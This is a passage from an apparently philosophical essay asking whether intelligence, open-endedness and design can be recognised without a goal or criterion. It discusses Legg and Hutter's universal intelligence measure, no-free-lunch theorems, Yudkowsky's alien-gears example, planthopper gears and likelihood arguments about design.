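The losses rise along each row because the laboratory keeps moving into unfamiliar territory. They decrease down each column because the earlier papers help the student understand the later ones.

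### The noisy television

Random noise is the obvious problem for any account based on novelty, since every screen of television static is different from the last. Suppose a simple television shows one of eight patterns at random with equal probability, and an observer's loss is log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*) bits, where *p* is the probability the observer gave to the pattern shown. An observer who starts by giving a probability of 1/2 to one pattern and 1/14 to each of the other seven has an average loss of about 3.46 bits. After the observer learns from watching that all eight are equally likely, the average falls to 3 bits.

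The television static fails the first condition, novelty, even though nobody can predict the next pattern. An observer who stopped learning at the start would have the same average loss of 3.46 bits on every later pattern, so patterns further ahead are no harder to predict than nearer ones.

Somebody could instead keep switching the television to channels that show completely different kinds of noise. Each new channel may be novel, but the earlier channels don't help the observer predict it, so the television fails the second condition. The definition excludes both televisions without using usefulness or taste as a criterion.

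But the loss function reflects the observer's taste. Hughes and colleagues say that the interesting parts of an artefact are the features the observer chooses to learn about. The student probably cares about a paper's method and ignores its font, but a typographer might do the reverse, so they could disagree about whether the same laboratory is open-ended. Hughes and colleagues also require observers to fix the loss function in advance, without knowing anything about the system. Otherwise an observer could ignore the system's artefacts, make up a more interesting sequence, and give the system credit for it. The rule is like making the boy in the forest paint his targets before he shoots.

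A system can also be open-ended while pursuing an ordinary goal, because open-endedness describes how a series of results looks to somebody trying to follow it. One of Hughes and colleagues' examples is AlphaGo, whose only goal was to win. They count it as open-ended because expert players could keep learning from its surprising strategies.

### Learning as its own reward

In Schmidhuber's theory, the learner itself judges what is interesting. Its reward is compression progress, the number of bits it saves by finding a shorter description of what it has already observed. Suppose a learner records 1,000 coin tosses that alternate between heads and tails. Before noticing the pattern, it needs 1,000 bits to store them. If the rule "alternate, starting with heads" takes 30 bits, discovering it earns a reward of 970 bits. The learner then gets bored with alternating tosses, because the rule already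 predicts them and they earn no further reward.

Hughes and colleagues restate their definition in terms similar to Schmidhuber's, saying that the observer needs fewer bits to describe an artefact after seeing more of the earlier ones. The main difference is that their definition is meant for classifying systems from the outside, while Schmidhuber's account gives a learner a reason to look at one thing rather than another.

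Compression progress is the most promising candidate for a standard that nobody has to supply from outside. But it doesn't depend on what a pattern is about. If a repeating wallpaper design and a regularity in the motion of the planets saved the same number of bits, the learner would get the same reward for finding either. Most people would rather know about the planets, so compression progress can explain curiosity better than it can which discoveries are worth keeping.

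### Information that improves performance

*An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (Zhu and Van Roy, June 2026) makes a similar objection to Hughes and colleagues' definition. An agent could keep producing new and learnable behaviour without getting better at anything. Zhu and Van Roy's own definition therefore measures only information that helps an agent obtain a reward.

They call this measure the bit-equivalent. For a given level of expected reward, it is the least information about the environment that an agent needs, on average, to choose an action that achieves it:

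*B*<sub>ρ</sub> = inf I(θ; *A*), over all ways of choosing *A* whose expected reward is at least ρ

Here θ stands for the unknown facts about the environment, *A* is the action, and I(θ; *A*) measures how much the action depends on those facts. Suppose one of eight boxes contains a prize worth 1. An agent that chooses at random needs no information and wins 1/8 on average, while one that always finds the prize needs 3 bits, enough to identify one box in eight.

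Under this definition, an environment is open-ended if some agent can make the average bit-equivalent of its rewards grow in proportion to time. The boxes can't meet this condition, because the bit-equivalent never exceeds 3. Adding an encyclopaedia to every box wouldn't change this, because the agent could keep learning for years without learning anything that helped it choose a better box.

Zhu and Van Roy then construct an environment that does qualify. It amounts to an endless row of switches, each with a hidden value drawn from a bell curve with an average of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. The agent may turn on any finite number of switches, and its reward is the sum of their values plus some noise. Only about 16% of the switches have a positive value, so turning them on at random lowers the reward on average, but there are always more positive ones to find. An agent that only considers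 the first 100 switches can't get beyond 100 bits, while one that gradually considers more can keep improving.

The definition handles the wallpaper case, since learning about the wallpaper doesn't count unless it improves the reward. But this assumes that someone has already specified the reward, and the definition covers only bandit problems, in which the agent's actions don't change the choices it faces later. Zhu and Van Roy have shown that producing learnable novelty is different from getting better at something, but someone who cares about evolution's endless variety could reasonably say that "open-ended" never meant getting better.

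### Judges trained on human taste

Hughes and colleagues recognise that new and learnable results may not be worth having. They warn that a system exploring all of mathematics or every possible protein could get lost in obscure theorems and useless proteins. One remedy they discuss is to use a language model as a judge. Language models learn from human writing, so they can often predict what people would find interesting even though nobody has written down a rule for it.

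OMNI, a 2023 system, uses a language model in this way to choose which tasks an agent should practise. Lehman and Stanley, who invented novelty search, helped design this system, which supplements novelty with a judgement about what is interesting. Zhu and Van Roy list its 2025 successor, OMNI-EPIC, among the methods that use such judgements to generate new tasks or environments. OMNI-EPIC writes these as computer code. Hughes and colleagues describe an evolutionary program in which language models write variations of a text and rate their quality and diversity.

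These judges bring back a criterion but not a fixed goal. A judge can rate a proposed task as uninteresting, but nobody has to say in advance which task the system should end up with. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, stress that open-ended systems without a stated objective still favour some outcomes, because designers build their values into the process, sometimes by mistake. A language model adds preferences learned from its training data, and the designers may not know exactly what those preferences are.

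A model trained to judge what is interesting may also be worst at recognising the most original work. One trained on what biologists wrote before 1900 would probably not have rated Mendel's ratios as interesting. Novelty search would have been more likely to keep his paper, because it was unlike the others, but it would also have kept many unusual papers that were wrong. To tell his paper from those, someone had to ask whether the ratios explained inheritance.

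That question could wait until 1900 because libraries had kept the paper. A program that has room to store everything new can likewise produce new things without a fixed target and let whoever looks through its archive later choose among them. But in a space as large as Ventura and Brown's library of all possible books, almost every book is new. A program that kept books just because they differed from one another would fill its storage with gibberish, so it needs some way to judge what is worth reading before it chooses what to keep.

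## Definitions of intelligence and the goals they contain

Novelty search can achieve a lot without a target, though it still needs some kind of standard. Intelligence seems harder to separate from goals, because people usually call someone intelligent for achieving something. Several researchers have tried to define it without naming a goal, but some of their definitions only make the criterion more general, and others imply it with a word such as "useful" or "correct".

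### Squeezing the future

Yudkowsky found one such definition while writing a science-fiction story involving a device that made a certain outcome happen by constraining the events that led up to it (*My Naturalistic Awakening*, 2008). The device didn't think and hadn't evolved, but he saw that, like human intelligence and natural selection, it "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible". He preferred this description to "achieving goals" because the word "goal" suggests a mind that wants something, whereas a physical process can squeeze the future just by following the laws of physics.

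But squeezing the future into a narrow region isn't enough for intelligence. A marble dropped anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom, and we don't call the bowl intelligent. We also need a ranking of outcomes, as with the random chess player who predictably loses. Yudkowsky's definition leaves out wanting but still requires a criterion. His measure of optimisation in bits includes a ranking, and the same essay describes a mind as having a utility function, which someone could replace to make the mind steer the future anywhere.

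A ranking doesn't distinguish intelligence from power, either. One reader of *Optimization* objected that cutting off a man's limbs would make him less intelligent. Yudkowsky replied that it would only make him less powerful, because intelligence is the efficient use of the resources one has. He considers evolution stupid by this standard, since human engineers need far less time and material than an ecosystem of millions of species.

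The computer scientist Shane Legg objected that a tiny target is easy to find if every slope leads towards it, while a larger one can be almost impossible to find in a deceptive problem. He had already published his own measure, which tests an agent on many problems.

### A reward from every environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, surveyed definitions by psychologists and other experts and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They allow that an agent without any objective might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but say that nobody could observe its intelligence and that it would have no practical consequences. They include goals to make intelligence measurable, and don't claim to have proved that intelligence can't exist without goals.

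The agent also has to find out what its goal is. Building the goal in would limit the agent to that goal, and explaining it in words doesn't work even with an animal as intelligent as a dog. Legg and Hutter therefore use rewards, as animal trainers do. After each action, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, a number that indicates how good its situation is, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, it should always guess one head, which wins half the time. If each coin lands heads nine times in ten, guessing two heads wins 81% of the time, and an intelligent agent should notice this and switch.

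An agent's overall score is

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

Here π is the agent's policy, the rule that determines what it does in each situation. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1, and μ is one of them. V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Each extra bit of complexity halves the environment's weight.

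Unequal weights are unavoidable, because nobody can spread equal weights over infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because intelligent people favour simple explanations. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The formula 2*k*<sup>4</sup> − 20*k*<sup>3</sup> + 70*k*<sup>2</sup> − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four numbers, but then gives 58.

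Using many environments also helps separate intelligence from luck. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each in turn, handing over the note if the player says yes. An intelligent player will be saying yes every time by the thirteenth note, but the man plans to shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A dim player who never noticed the pattern may say no and survive. Saying yes was still the intelligent choice, and the measure can reflect this because such strange environments get little weight.

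A specialist such as Deep Blue gets a low score because it does very well in one fairly complex environment, chess, and badly almost everywhere else. It scores below a simple program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards. Nobody can calculate the exact scores, because no program can compute K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg, 2011) describes a prototype test that approximates the measure. Legg and a colleague used the test to evaluate several artificial agents.

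The formula doesn't specify a goal such as winning at chess, finding food or surviving. One environment may reward an agent for making a noise and another for keeping quiet, and both count towards the score. But every environment has a reward that the agent can fail to get, so the measure still has a criterion, though a very general one.

### Two buttons and two machines

The weights also determine how much each goal matters. Suppose an agent has two buttons and there are only two environments. Repeat rewards the agent for pressing the same button as last time, and Alternate rewards it for changing. Each gives a total reward of 1 to an agent that always presses the rewarded button. Agent A presses the same button nine times in ten, so its expected reward is 0.9 in Repeat and 0.1 in Alternate. Agent B changes buttons eight times in ten, so its expected reward is 0.2 in Repeat and 0.8 in Alternate.

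On the first reference machine, Repeat takes 2 bits to describe and Alternate takes 4, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/16. On the second machine, the description lengths and weights are swapped.

| Reference machine | Weight of Repeat | Weight of Alternate | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/4 | 1/16 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Second | 1/16 | 1/4 | 0.08 | 0.21 |

A is more intelligent on the first machine and B on the second, although neither has changed its behaviour.

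Learning can help an agent avoid this problem, but not when its first mistake is permanent. An agent C that tried both strategies and kept the one that earned more reward might expect 0.95 in each environment, and it would beat A and B on either machine. Now suppose that in a third environment, pressing the left button first brings full reward for ever and pressing the right button first brings none, while in a fourth the opposite is true. C has to press a button before it has learned anything, so learning can't help it choose.

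Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, used traps like these against the measure that Hutter had helped to invent. For any reference machine, a theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score. They proved that on some other machine the same agent scores arbitrarily close to 0, while other agents score close to 1. To do this, they constructed an environment that gives no reward ever again if the agent takes AIXI's first action, and full reward if it takes any other. They then chose a reference machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight.

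Leike and Hutter also proved that any policy a computer can follow, including "do nothing", can get as close as you like to the top score if the right machine is chosen. On that machine, the environment with the most weight behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but permanently stops giving rewards once the agent does anything else. The top score may be low, because doing nothing may bring very little reward, but no other agent can do much better. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

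The machines don't have to differ by much. If ordinary programs need ten extra bits on the rigged machine, their weights fall by a factor of 2<sup>10</sup>, or about a thousand, which leaves almost all the weight on the trap. Ten extra bits hardly matter when compressing a file of a million bits, so Kolmogorov complexity can be a fairly stable measure of how far a long file can be compressed, yet an unreliable basis for ranking agents.

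Once somebody has fixed the machine, every agent has a definite score, and if they fixed it before looking at the agents, the criterion is external. The theorems don't show that all rankings are equally good, or that two sensible machines would rank ordinary agents very differently. Leike and Hutter call their own rigged machines unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. They mention an attempt from 2010 that compared machines by how easily they could simulate one another, but the calculation had no stable answer. Requiring a machine to be easy to simulate on some standard machine leaves open which machine should be the standard. Hibbard (2011), in *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, also found that the measure is biased unless somebody restricts the choice of machine. So "entirely subjective" is fair if the machine is left open, but the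 subjective part is the choice of which environments count most, and people can argue about that choice.

### When every search method ties

One possible solution is to count all problems equally, at least where their number is finite. By David Wolpert and William Macready's no-free-lunch theorems for search, from the 1990s, any two search methods would then perform equally well on average. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) states the original result in terms of an average over all possible objective functions on a search space. The result holds for any measure of performance, provided that the methods never try the same candidate twice and learn about the problem only from the scores of candidates they have tried.

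In a simple example, each of three boxes may or may not contain a prize, so there are eight possible arrangements, and a searcher may open two boxes. A searcher who works from left to right finds at least one prize in six of the eight arrangements. So does one who opens the middle box first and uses the result to decide where to look next. The result doesn't help because, whatever the first box contained, each of the other boxes holds a prize in half of the remaining arrangements.

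Wolpert (2020) argues in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that, averaged over all possible landscapes, walking uphill finds the lowest point as well as walking downhill does. Most of these landscapes are noise, so you can't use the height of one spot to predict the height of the next.

Wolpert doesn't think that real problems are evenly distributed. He uses the even average to show that a method's success depends on how well it fits the problems it is likely to meet. An uneven distribution doesn't by itself justify any particular method, because it might favour the uphill walker. Hutter has dismissed the theorem as a myth with little practical importance, arguing that "we usually do not care about the maximum of white noise functions". The two positions are compatible, because Hutter is making the kind of assumption about real problems that Wolpert says we need.

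Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state that when every problem in a set is equally likely, all methods tie if and only if shuffling the scores among the candidates always produces another problem in the set. If exactly one of the three boxes holds a prize and it could be any of them, the condition holds and no order of opening is best. If the prize is never in the right-hand box, the condition fails, and opening that box first wastes time. Igel and Toussaint report that the kinds of problem people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy the condition.

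The theorems therefore allow for general intelligence, but they imply that nobody can be good at achieving goals in general if every conceivable goal counts equally. Hibbard proved a similar result for a simplified version of Legg and Hutter's measure. A definition that ranks problem solvers has to include an assumption about which problems matter, though it can be as broad as "simple patterns are common". This supports the general-assumption version of Yudkowsky's thesis as a claim about what intelligence is, but doesn't settle what an observer has to believe to recognise it.

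### Predicting rain

Prediction seems to depend less on goals, because a forecast is right or wrong whatever anybody wants. Compression is closely related, since a program that predicts a text well can store it in less space. Prediction also largely avoids the problem with reference machines. Leike and Hutter note that changing the machine changes the limit on an ideal predictor's mistakes only by a constant, however long the sequence. A predictor still sees what comes next after a wrong prediction, whereas an agent that falls into a trap can't recover.

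In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) compares six definitions and finds prediction the most promising, but not sufficient. In Chen's first example, two people expect rain, but only one takes an umbrella. If intelligence is prediction, they are equally intelligent, which Chen considers a weakness of the definition. But they may be equally intelligent, because the one without an umbrella might enjoy getting wet. Chen's second example is more convincing. A weather forecasting system predicts rain better than either person but does nothing with the forecast, and many people would hesitate to call it intelligent.

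Chen therefore redefines intelligence as "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". This deals with the forecasting system by reintroducing a goal, because nothing counts as a benefit unless some outcomes are better than others. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) also rejects prediction alone as a definition of intelligence, on the grounds that it satisfies none of five established definitions. But Legg and Hutter's definition, one of the five, explicitly mentions goals, so a definition without goals was bound to fail at least that one.

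Someone could accept that forecasting systems are intelligent and keep the simpler definition. That definition would still have a general criterion, accuracy, which forecasts can fail to meet. Applying it would also require deciding what to predict. If one system forecasts where every leaf on a lawn will land and another forecasts whether a bridge will collapse, we can't judge from their accuracy alone which is the greater achievement.

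*Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) defines intelligence as the capacity to acquire, compress and use "useful internal structure" to improve prediction, control and robustness, with limited energy, time and memory. The definition excludes a large table of random numbers, which has plenty of structure but no use. The word "useful" implies a criterion, although the definition doesn't name a goal. A thermostat that held a room at 5°C could control the temperature as well as one that held it at 20°C, but most people would find only the second one useful.

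### How quickly someone learns

François Chollet, an artificial intelligence researcher, proposed in 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a learner acquires new skills, given its experience and prior knowledge. Suppose two students can both solve 90% of a set of chess problems, one after 50 hours of practice and the other after five. On Chollet's view, the second student is more intelligent, unless she already knew a similar game.

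This definition handles some cases better than a measure of performance does. Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child makes mistakes that any adult would avoid, but may learn new things much faster. A measure of learning efficiency would also count every attempt against someone who, like Cicero's archer, succeeds only by trying repeatedly.

This definition has no overall goal, but each skill has its own. We can't say that the students have learned to solve chess problems unless we know what counts as a solution. We also need to decide which skills to include, because a student who learns chess quickly may be slow to learn the violin. The criterion is general, as in Legg and Hutter's measure, but it now applies to the tasks the agent learns rather than to the agent's performance.

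### More things of the same kind

Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, wanted a definition that doesn't depend on specific tasks or goals. He objected that Legg and Hutter's definition is hard to apply to a program that generates pictures, because such a program may have no clear environment or reward. He proposed defining intelligence as the ability to take examples of a concept and produce more. For instance, someone shown a horse as an example of transport could respond with a car.

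To measure this, Ng uses a set of judges, *F*, which may be people or programs. Each judge *f* gives every item a score from 0 to 1, and a rule σ summarises the scores. If *S* is the set of original examples and *Ŝ* the set of new ones, the system is intelligent to within a tolerance ε when

sup<sub>*f*∈*F*</sub> |σ(*f*(*S*)) − σ(*f*(*Ŝ*))| ≤ ε

Roughly, this means that no judge sees a difference larger than ε between the two sets. For example, if ε is 0.1 and the judge who sees the biggest difference gives the originals an average score of 0.90 and the new items 0.85, the system passes.

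The choice of concept and judges contains an unstated criterion. A horse is also an example of a mammal, and if "mammal" is the chosen concept, a cow is a good answer but a car isn't. Ng replies that the choice isn't arbitrary, because concepts that serve human needs, or that suit some other environment, become more common. But this explanation relies on needs, which are another criterion. His definition is also very broad, since he accepts a species producing new generations as a valid expression of intelligence.

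Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, uses a formula that seems to mention no goal at all:

*I*(*S*) = log *N*(*S*) / *C*(*S*)

The density of a system *S* is log₂ *N* divided by *C*, where *N* is the number of independent outputs the system can produce in response to different inputs and *C* is the number of bits needed to describe it. Outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help to predict another. A multiplication table for single digits has 100 entries and takes about 700 bits, so its density is about 0.01. The usual method for long multiplication takes about 800 bits and works for numbers of any length. For two numbers of *n* digits, its density is about 6.6*n*/800, or 0.83 when *n* is 100. Choi says that a system knows a subject if its density keeps growing as the problems get larger while its description stays the same length.

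The formula distinguishes a rule from a list of memorised answers. But a program that repeats the two numbers it receives might take only 50 bits, and its outputs are as independent as its inputs, so its density would be 16 times that of the multiplication method. To prefer the program that multiplies, we have to say that its answers are correct and that the copies are not. Choi does require correct answers when he explains what knowing means, and he says that intelligence is always relative to some domain. Requiring correct answers ranks the two programs, so his definition still contains a criterion, which is implicit in the domain.

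### The weather as an alien intelligence

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist, comes closest to removing the criterion. The Wolfram Institute's *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology* sets out his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which states that almost any system whose behaviour isn't obviously simple performs computations as sophisticated as any other's. The essay imagines a spacecraft that reaches a planet covered in swirling patterns, like Jupiter's Great Red Spot. It sends down a probe, the pattern changes slightly, and it sends another. The spacecraft then visits Earth and exchanges radio signals with a mobile phone mast. Wolfram argues that both exchanges are physical processes and that their computations are equally sophisticated, so if we call what happens on Earth intelligent, we should also call the swirls and our own weather intelligent.

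Wolfram's definition of intelligence in *A New Kind of Science* has almost no criterion, because nearly everything complicated qualifies. He says people don't usually call such systems intelligent because they prefer what is familiar. In his view, the difficulty lies in finding systems "whose details happen to be similar enough to us as humans" for us to recognise their behaviour as intelligent. His account of how people recognise intelligence therefore relies on an unstated criterion of resemblance to humans. This resemblance includes having purposes, since Wolfram says there is no obvious way to attribute purposes to the weather's computations.

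The principle is a bold generalisation from experiments with simple programs, and storms may not satisfy it. Even if it is true, it doesn't address what we usually want to know when we ask whether something is intelligent. The same laptop can run a champion chess program, a program that picks legal moves at random or a simulation of a storm, and it is equally capable of computation in each case. Choi would add that a universal computer with no program has a density of zero. The first program is better at chess than the second because it wins, and Wolfram's principle gives no basis for ranking winning above losing.

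## Recognising a designed object whose purpose is unknown

Nobody can tell that a chess program plays well without knowing what counts as winning. Yet Yudkowsky's traveller recognises the alien machine, with its meshing gears and superconducting cables, as the work of intelligence without any guess about what it does. Yudkowsky raised the example as a difficulty for his own view, because the traveller can't identify any goal the makers had.

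His answer goes roughly as follows:

1. The traveller needs a reason to single out the machine. If a clump of dirt would be just as good a design, the traveller has no more reason to suspect a maker here than behind a rainstorm.
2. Makers who want the same sort of thing tomorrow as today will want tools that keep working. Hard metal keeps its shape, so it serves a great many purposes.
3. Many purposes also require moving force from the place that generates it to somewhere else. Gears do this if they mesh, but most shapes picked at random would fail to mesh or would fly apart.
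4. So the traveller can recognise good solutions to these instrumental problems without knowing the makers' terminal goals.
5. But the traveller would expect such solutions only from makers whose goals are fairly regular over time and from place to place. If their goals were like static on a television screen, nobody could tell their work from chance.

Yudkowsky doesn't claim that every possible mind would want gears. He thinks minds with completely disorderly goals would mostly fail to achieve them, whatever tools they had.

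His argument depends on slightly more than regularity. Visitors who see aliens making cheesecakes in many places over many years can conclude from the repetition alone that the aliens like cheesecake. The traveller has only one machine, and so relies more on the belief that durable parts and moving forces are useful for many goals. A maker who had always wanted fine dust spread evenly over the ground would also have stable goals, but the traveller could walk across the dust without noticing that it was designed.

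### How much the traveller must assume

Suppose the traveller initially thinks an object on this planet is 1,000 times as likely to have arisen by chance as to have been made. Chance would produce meshing gears with probability 10<sup>−9</sup>, and a maker with regular goals would produce them with probability 10<sup>−2</sup>. The gears are therefore ten million times as likely if there is a maker, so finding them changes the odds from 1,000 to 1 against a maker to 10,000 to 1 in favour.

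A maker with random goals would be no more likely than chance to produce gears. Both probabilities are then 10<sup>−9</sup>, and the odds stay at 1,000 to 1 against.

The traveller doesn't have to be sure that the makers' goals are regular. If only some possible makers have regular goals and the rest have random ones, the gears have these effects:

| Share of possible makers with regular goals | Odds of a maker to chance after seeing the gears |
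|---|---|
| All | 10,000 to 1 |
| One in 100 | 100 to 1 |
| One in 10,000 | 1 to 1 |
| None | 1 to 1,000 |

The general-assumption version of the thesis can therefore require very little of an observer and still have some content. An observer who thinks regular goals have only a one-in-a-hundred chance should still conclude from the gears that there was a maker, but can't learn anything from them if that chance is set at zero.

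### Gears on an insect's legs

Evolution is a third possibility, besides chance and a maker. One of Yudkowsky's readers objected that evolution has also built gears and electrical conductors, though it isn't intelligent. Burrows and Sutton (2013) found gears in young planthoppers of the species *Issus coleoptratus*. In *Interacting Gears Synchronize Propulsive Leg Movements in a Jumping Insect*, they described these as the first known animal gears that mesh and turn like those in a machine. Each hind leg has a curved strip near the top, less than half a millimetre long, with 10 to 12 teeth that mesh with those on the other leg.

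The fastest of these insects took off in about two milliseconds. Their hind legs swing beneath the body, so an insect would spin if its legs moved at different times. A nerve impulse lasts about a millisecond, which is too long to coordinate the legs precisely, but the gears keep the legs' movements within about 30 microseconds of each other. When Burrows and Sutton worked the tendon of the jumping muscle in one leg, the other leg moved too, even in a dead insect. Sometimes the teeth slipped past each other at the start of a jump, and the second leg followed only once a tooth had caught.

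The shape of the teeth also suits the task. Each has a curve at its base, which in manufactured gears makes a tooth less likely to shear off. The planthopper's teeth are lopsided, and its gears are powered in only one direction, whereas manufactured teeth are often symmetrical so that they can work in both. The insects lose their gears when they moult into adults, possibly because adults don't moult again and so couldn't replace a broken tooth. Burrows told Inside Science that the likeness to manufactured gears was "a convergence on a solution to the same problem".

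So meshing gears are evidence of optimisation, but not specifically of intelligence. Suppose the alien planet has life, and the traveller initially thinks evolution is 100 times as likely as a maker to be responsible for an object there. Suppose also that evolution would produce meshing gears with probability 10<sup>−6</sup>. Multiplying each starting weight by the probability of gears gives the new weights:

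| Explanation | Weight before | Probability of meshing gears | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 1,000 | 10<sup>−9</sup> | 0.000001 |
| Evolution | 100 | 10<sup>−6</sup> | 0.0001 |
| Maker with regular goals | 1 | 10<sup>−2</sup> | 0.01 |

A maker is now 100 times as likely as evolution. But the traveller may then discover that the gears are on the leg of a creature that hatched from an egg. If that discovery is 100,000 times as likely when evolution produced the gears as when a maker did, the odds become 1,000 to 1 in favour of evolution.

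Yudkowsky's readers suggested other ways to tell evolution and intelligence apart. One proposed looking for materials that take far more heat to make than the surroundings provide, because organisms use metals but don't smelt them. Another imagined alien "bees" that assemble metal machines by instinct, and expected all their machines to be much alike. Factory goods are also alike, so a more informative test would be whether the builders change the design when conditions change.

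These tests depend on beliefs about how intelligent makers work, for example, that they can use furnaces or adapt a plan. We can't replace those beliefs by assuming that makers have regular goals, because evolution passes the same test without having goals. Natural selection can favour the same kind of leg for thousands of generations, and that regularity is enough to produce gears.

### Bombs and salt crystals

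One reader objected that a bomb is a machine meant to fly apart, so anyone who calls the gears well designed because they hold together is already guessing what they are for. The reader is right, but the objection mostly supports Yudkowsky, who also thinks the traveller must be using some criterion.

The bomb does show that "well made" needs a more specific criterion than "made". If the gears were supposed to fly apart, the traveller would be wrong about their quality but right that somebody had made them. William Paley, the English clergyman who used a watch to argue for the existence of God, wrote that a watch would still show design if it often went wrong or had a few parts whose use nobody could discover. Even a bomb usually needs a casing and a fuse that last until someone uses it.

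Other readers thought the traveller needs to know about nature rather than goals. One imagined a salt crystal shaped like a perfect dodecahedron, a solid with twelve identical faces. Salt naturally forms cubes, so the crystal would be strong evidence of a maker even though it has no apparent use. An ordinary pile of mud takes far more information to describe exactly, but nobody infers a maker from it.

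The crystal is a better counterexample than the bomb because it doesn't solve any obvious instrumental problem. But knowledge of nature isn't enough to recognise design. The exact arrangement of grains in the mud is extremely improbable, like a jumbled sequence of coin tosses, yet it isn't evidence of design. The observer must also think a maker is more likely than nature to produce the object.

For the crystal, that probability can be small. Suppose nature would produce such a crystal with probability 10<sup>−9</sup> and a maker with probability 10<sup>−6</sup>. Finding the crystal then multiplies the odds of a maker by 1,000, which is enough to bring the traveller from initial doubt to even odds. The traveller only has to believe that makers occasionally want simple shapes. That is still a belief about goals, but not about usefulness, so the argument about gears and metal doesn't cover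 every case.

An object can also be evidence of intelligence even if nobody wanted to make it. As one reader observed, a garbage heap looks unnatural to people who know what nature on Earth is like, but it isn't a machine. Somebody who recognised broken glass and scraps of wire in it could infer that intelligent beings lived nearby. Nobody set out to produce the heap, though people had goals when they made and used the things in it.

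### Looking for what people make

Another objection is that the traveller only recognises what looks like human technology. In *Detecting Intelligence*, Montañez discusses a related "objection of the unknown agent", that we might fail to detect a mind very different from ours. He replies that such a mind might still make things similar to ours, and that we can detect it to the extent that it does. He thinks the objection shows only that we might miss some intelligent makers, not that we might see intelligence where there is none.

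The planthopper has gears that resemble gears made by people, but evolution produced them. Montañez cites these gears as a reason to think that a mind behind nature might be similar enough to ours for us to detect. Since evolution can also explain the resemblance, the gears support his explanation only if they are more likely to occur with such a mind than without one.

Resemblance also doesn't fully explain the traveller's confidence. An engineer can work out that an alien cable carries current unusually well, and recognise that as an achievement, even if the cable looks nothing like a human one. People may have learned what is useful from their own technology, but they can apply that knowledge to unfamiliar things.

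In practice, people often use much simpler methods. Wolfram reports in *Recognizing artifacts* that the usual way to find buildings in aerial photographs, or wrecked aircraft in sonar images of the seabed, is to look for straight edges. This can go wrong with natural crystals, which may look as if somebody cut them. Regularly shaped clouds also lead people to report flying saucers.

A program that looks for straight edges has no beliefs about goals. If it reliably finds buildings, then identifying the work of intelligent beings doesn't require such beliefs. Yudkowsky's claim would then be too strong if it covers every possible detector. But the program works because builders have fairly regular habits and often want flat walls, and because somebody chose a feature that is uncommon in the surrounding landscape. It would be of little use on a planet where the inhabitants built round houses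 among cubic crystals.

Archaeologists have a harder task with stone tools, because falling rocks can also chip flint. According to Wolfram, they have mostly compared doubtful stones with known tools that fit a gradual historical development. They can also look for traces of the hundreds of orderly blows needed to make a typical flint arrowhead, and sometimes for microscopic signs of a particular use. When they can't tell whether people arranged some soil or rocks, they often look for a relation to the landscape that would suggest a purpose. So archaeologists use evidence about purpose when they can get it, but even without it they can find signs of how somebody made a stone tool.

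### What a designer would have done

Philosophers have debated similar inferences for much longer, usually in response to William Paley. He argued that anyone who found a watch on a heath would infer a watchmaker, and that living things, which are also intricate and well suited to their tasks, must have a designer too. The philosopher Elliott Sober interprets this argument as a comparison of likelihoods. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, not the probability of the hypothesis itself. A watch is much more likely to exist if someone designed it than if random physical processes assembled it. Paley thought the same was true of an eye, but Charles Darwin later added a third explanation, variation and selection.

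How likely an outcome is, if someone designed it, depends on what the designer would want. Fitelson, Stephens and Sober, in *How Not to Detect Design*, discuss Nicholas Caputo, a Democratic official in New Jersey who decided which party was listed first on the ballot. He said he drew lots fairly, but he put the Democrats first in 40 of 41 elections. Being listed first helps a party, and judges decided that he had rigged the order.

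In a fair draw, the probability of the Democrats coming first exactly 40 times is 41/2<sup>41</sup>, or about one in 54 billion. If Caputo had cheated by giving them a 95% chance each time, the probability would be 41 × 0.95<sup>40</sup> × 0.05, or about 26%, which is about 14 billion times as high. If he had cheated for the Republicans and given the Democrats a 5% chance, the probability would be about 4 × 10<sup>−51</sup>, far lower than in a fair draw. "Caputo rigged it" is therefore a good explanation only if we assume he wanted to help the Democrats, and his party membership supports that assumption.

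Sober makes the same criticism of arguments for a designer of living things. If nobody says what the designer wanted or was able to do, the hypothesis doesn't predict anything. Lutz (2025), in *Intelligent Design, Testability, and Heuristics*, gives this argument a logical form. A theory *T* raises the probability of an observation *O*, given background assumptions *A*, when

Pr(*O* | *T*, *A*) > Pr(*O* | *A*)

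For any designer who would probably have produced the object *O*, we can consistently imagine another who probably would not have. Assuming only that some designer exists therefore doesn't raise the probability of *O*. By Bayes' theorem, observing *O* can't raise the probability that one exists.

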